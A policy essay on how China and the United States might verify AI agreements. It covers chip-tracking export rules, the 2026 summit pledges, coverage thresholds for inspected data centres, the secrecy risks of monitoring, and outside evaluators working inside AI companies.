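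The H20 is an AI processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to satisfy American export rules. The American government restricted its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and remotely shutting them down was mature.

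Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in August that they had no kill switches either, and that building one in would create a weakness that hackers could exploit.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a hidden function. But the American interest in tracking was real, since members of Congress had introduced a bill to require it that May. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers were in the packaging or the servers, not in Nvidia's chips, so they do not confirm the Chinese allegation. They do show that a buyer could receive a tracked machine even if the supplier's assurances about the chip were true.

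Beijing also had a commercial motive, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's more powerful H200s while China built up its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The H20 dispute therefore cannot show whether China would refuse a device whose functions it had agreed to and whose design it could examine, and nobody had offered it such a device.

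American officials are just as wary of Chinese equipment. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds. A Chinese network tap in an American data centre would face at least as much suspicion.

### American proposals to track chips abroad

The Chip Security Act, the bill that alarmed the Chinese regulator, aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals that a chip sends in reply to a request for its location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and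 potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could meet the bill's requirements. Foster wants the bill to pass and had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

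The bill was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Under the chip bill, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

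Such a rule resembles a monitoring treaty in one respect, because equipment on foreign soil would report on itself to another government. It differs in most others:

| | American export rule | Monitoring treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The buyer, as a condition of sale | The host state |
| Where the monitored chips are | Outside the United States | In both countries |
| What the device checks | Location | Location, and perhaps the work a chip is doing |
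| Who receives the data | The chipmaker and the US government | Whoever the treaty names |
| What happens after a refusal | The supplier can stop selling | The other side can use the dispute procedure or withdraw |

Suppose a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. The Malaysian company accepts the tracking software because it wants the chips. The Chinese developer has no say, the Malaysian government may have had none either, and no American data centre has to accept anything in return. The arrangement works as long as the Malaysian company wants more chips or repairs.

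An American export rule does not work for chips that China makes itself, so it will cover a smaller share of the computing that a treaty would need to monitor as Huawei's output grows. China would have to add a similar function to Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to accept it in chips at home.

The export rule might still help future negotiators by showing how well location checks work on large numbers of chips. It could also make an agreement harder, because Chinese officials will have first encountered the technology as a way to deny them chips. A treaty could use the same hardware for its location checks, but the host state would need a different reason to trust them.

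### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American summary of the visit, which announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese summary added that AI must stay under human control.

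Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

None of these agreements includes monitoring. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the September measures have no means of verification or enforcement and are not arms control. She describes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

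The incident channel will carry only what each government chooses to report. Inspectors checked notifications under New START, but none will check these reports. The pledge on military decisions would be hard to check with any instrument. A camera in a command post could show an officer at a screen, but not whether the officer had considered the machine's advice or just pressed a key.

Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries could exchange these methods without admitting anyone to a data centre, and shared methods could later help define what inspectors should look for.

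Trump has been blunt about his reluctance to go further. After the September summit he put the American lead at between one and two years and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He was speaking about integration with China in general, not inspectors, but an administration with this view would probably not want Chinese instruments beside its best chips.

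### What experts from both countries have proposed

Shortly before the September summit, an American and a Chinese scholar published recommendations that the press described as nuclear-style safeguards. The recommendations Reuters described differ from what nuclear inspectors call safeguards, which are cameras, seals and accounts of nuclear material.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out an American and a Chinese view. The writers are Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, according to the Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted red lines around nuclear weapons, a shared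 definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. These ideas come from nuclear crisis diplomacy and need no equipment at either country's data centres. Neither government had endorsed them.

A second joint effort deals with verification directly. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examine how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. The 12 Chinese and Western authors discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

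- **Oversight-based verification.** A visit by an auditor who reads test records and questions staff would fit most naturally here.
- **Proof-based verification.** A cryptographic proof that a declared computation really took place is an obvious candidate.
- **Infrastructure-based verification.** Power meters, network taps and functions built into chips seem to belong in this group, which is the closest to installed equipment.

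A host might accept one kind of check and refuse another. For example, a government that would never allow a foreign tap might let its own auditors produce evidence, or let a company publish a proof. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with authorities and companies in both countries.

Experts also disagree about whether the official dialogue should discuss limits at all. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises a proposal by the former official Chris McGuire to seek constraints on both countries' AI, because it would treat the talks as an arms control negotiation. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, where it sees the clearest chance of early cooperation. If the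 talks follow that advice, they will produce no limits on either country's computing for inspectors to verify at data centres.

### One site each, or every site above a threshold

If the governments ever agreed on a limit, they would have to decide which sites to monitor. The INF Treaty's rule of one plant each was easy to defend, but applying it to data centres would produce a very uneven result.

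Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If each country opened its site, the monitoring would cover about fourteen times as much computing on the American side:

1 / 0.07 ≈ 14.3

American critics could say that the United States had opened fourteen times as much computing capacity for the same right. But the difference in assurance is smaller than that ratio suggests, because a smaller site can still break a ban on training runs above a fixed size by running for longer. A run that took Colossus 2 one week would take Horinger about 100 days. Exposure also does not rise in proportion to the number of chips, since a small site can hold a company's most valuable model.

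The greater weakness of monitoring only one site in each country is that either country could train a banned model elsewhere. A rule covering every site above a threshold, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, avoids this if the threshold is low enough. The threshold also determines who bears the burden of monitoring.

Suppose Colossus 2 counts as 100 units of computing, and the United States has five sites of that size and 20 sites of 20 units, for a total of 900. Suppose also that China has five sites of 7 units and 25 sites of 3 units, for a total of 110. These figures are invented, except that the ratio between the two countries' largest sites follows Epoch AI's estimate.

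| Rule | American sites covered | Share of American computing | Chinese sites covered | Share of Chinese computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One site each | 1 | 11% | 1 | 6% |
| Every site above 50 units | 5 | 56% | 0 | 0% |
| Every site above 5 units | 25 | 100% | 5 | 32% |
| Every site above 2 units | 25 | 100% | 30 | 100% |

All three threshold rules are formally reciprocal because their wording is the same for both countries, but at 50 units the United States would host monitors at five sites and China would host none. Only the lowest threshold covers everything in both countries. China would then have more sites under inspection and the United States about eight times as much computing, so each could complain that it had the heavier burden.

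The unit of measurement could also favour one country. Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. If they needed twice as much electricity for the same work, a 10-megawatt threshold would cover Chinese sites with half the computing power of the smallest American sites it covered. China would presumably prefer a threshold based on operations, which are harder for inspectors to measure from outside.

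No threshold would stay adequate for long. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 next year at the slower rate and about 170 at the faster one. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies that had not expected foreign inspectors.

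Any rule based on territory would handle some sites poorly. Chinese companies rent computing in South-East Asia, and a treaty limited to sites in China and the United States would not cover it. Malaysia or Singapore would also have to consent, though neither may have helped negotiate the treaty. The United States has been tightening its restrictions on such rentals, which may reduce the problem before any treaty has to address it.

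Military data centres are a harder case. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in them, and that even an honest state must show its rivals that it has no large undeclared stock. The nuclear powers could leave military sites out of their voluntary offers to the IAEA without doing much damage, because everyone knew that they had nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could not safely make the same exception, because a military site could hold enough chips to train a banned model within days.

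### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

Even under a perfectly balanced rule, each host would still ask what the instruments might reveal. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence policy, argues that better monitoring can make this problem worse. It considers an agreement under which China and the United States would declare every training run above a set size in advance. This would give each side some warning of what the other was building, without capping either side's progress.

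The article's argument starts from a finding, which it credits to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, that access that reassures the inspecting side can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later conflict. This problem is most serious where permitted and forbidden work share a building. A missile silo is easy to tell apart from civilian industry, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large data centres fall between the two because they are easy to spot from outside but do many kinds of work inside.

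To check a declared run, monitors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The monitors could also learn from the answers how quickly the host can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its security agencies. Withholding some of this information would protect the host but leave more doubt, which domestic opponents could use to demand further access.

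Analysts can use AI to combine modest compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and records of electricity use, a difficulty that missile inspectors did not have. They can also store the reports and study them again with better models in five years. A host has to consider what its reports might reveal then as well as now.

Even an instrument that sends only one word a day, "training" or "idle", can reveal a developer's plans. If a year of these reports shows training runs of 30, 45 and 90 days with regular gaps between them, the inspecting side can work out the developer's schedule and when the next model is likely to be ready.

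The strongest reply comes from people who design privacy-preserving checks. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, one party can run an agreed program on its own private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, while revealing only the result. A treaty monitor could learn that a training run was within the limit without learning anything about the model.

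*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the principle to whole data centres. As with the fingerprinting gateway, the host commits to its records first, and an isolated facility later checks a random sample. The designers might eventually replace the facility with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but they do not yet consider these mature enough to be the first choice.

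These designs answer much of the objection because they keep the stronger evidence in a closed room and let out only the answer. Inspectors therefore don't have to handle the evidence themselves, as the dilemma assumes they must. The instrument in the example could likewise send the same signal every day, rather than "training" or "idle", and change it only after a violation. An honest host's signals would then reveal nothing about its schedule, and the inspecting side would still learn of a violation promptly.

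False alarms would undo some of that protection. If the instrument at each of 50 sites wrongly reported a violation on 1 per cent of days, inspectors would have about 180 false alarms a year to investigate, perhaps on site. Each investigation could expose information the instrument had kept hidden, so a host would care as much about the error rate as about the encryption.

An agreement's rules can also require a host to disclose information, however carefully the instruments protect its secrets. The agreement described in War on the Rocks requires a host to declare large training runs in advance, which tells its rival when they will start. A ban on large runs is stricter but could be easier to monitor discreetly, because monitoring a compliant host would always show the same result, that there were no large runs.

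Flexible instruments bring another risk, because a host might fear that its rival would demand a new check every year. Similarly, inspectors who could adjust the threshold on a plutonium detector could work out the hidden mass. The tap-based system's designers present it as a platform that could distinguish training from other work, check that only approved models run, and verify other rules. Governments might value a system that could adapt to a new agreement. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, says that some tools can check several rules while others suit only one claim, and asks governments and companies which claims matter most. A suspicious host would have reason to prefer a tool that can check only one claim.

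A War on the Rocks article proposes a requirement it calls "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. The article treats the possibility of achieving this against a hostile state as conjecture. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, and concludes that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. It recommends developing private and affordable checks now, and building an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

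Technology cannot make a country willing to accept monitoring. War on the Rocks assumes that both countries want warning more than surprise. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, and might refuse even a device that revealed only whether it was complying.

### Companies as a second host

Private companies own most of the large American data centres, and several may have an interest in the same building. For example, a cloud company may own the chips and rent them to an AI developer, whose customers may include a hospital. A network tap installed by foreign inspectors could affect all three, although only the government would have signed the treaty.

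Governments can bind companies by law. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a 1998 act that directs officials to ask for a company's consent before an international inspection and to seek a warrant if the company refuses. But those inspections last only a few days. A tap that ran all year would be a heavier burden, and American companies would probably challenge it in court.

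They could also try to stop the law. Eastland recounts how Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign in 2025 that removed an earlier restriction on chip exports from the defence bill. They could lobby in a similar way against a treaty that required the Senate's approval.

The cost of monitoring is easier to estimate than the value of a secret. At $30,000 a chip, a site's 100,000 H100s are worth $3 billion. If slower connections and repeated calculations took up 2 per cent of their capacity, the owner would lose the use of chips worth $60 million. A company would accept this loss more readily if its competitors faced the same requirements, so a threshold that covered all large developers would help.

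Monitoring could also make it harder for AI companies to protect customers' data. Under the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, the host must store the original traffic for later checks. Some AI companies promise business customers that they will delete their messages within 30 days. A company could keep that promise only if inspectors chose their samples within that time, and even then a sample might contain a patient's medical question. The company would need to know who could enter the checking facility and how the facility erased its copies.

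Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. The rules do not give independent evaluators continuing access to a model while a company develops it. Chinese developers are therefore used to officials inspecting their work, but accepting foreign monitoring equipment would be a much larger step.

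Some American executives have asked for more scrutiny. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access to models during training. He combined this with proposed measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge the safety benefits of such a proposal together with its effects on competition.

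### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American AI companies accepted a form of outside scrutiny in late 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

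The comparison with installed equipment is limited, because the evaluators are people whom the companies chose and admitted under negotiated contracts. No foreign government receives their notes. At Votkinsk, by contrast, a treaty gave American inspectors the right to be at the gate, and the factory could not choose who came.

Still, the arrangements show that a company can give outsiders some access to its most valuable work when it has a say in what information they release. They also show that the company can withhold much of the evidence. In November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based partly on the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

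Readers who trust METR can accept its conclusion without seeing that evidence. A Chinese official would have much less reason to do so, and the redacted material is what a rival developer would most like to read. An assessment like this would reassure Beijing only if someone Beijing trusted saw the evidence inside Anthropic, or if both governments trusted a machine that had examined it.
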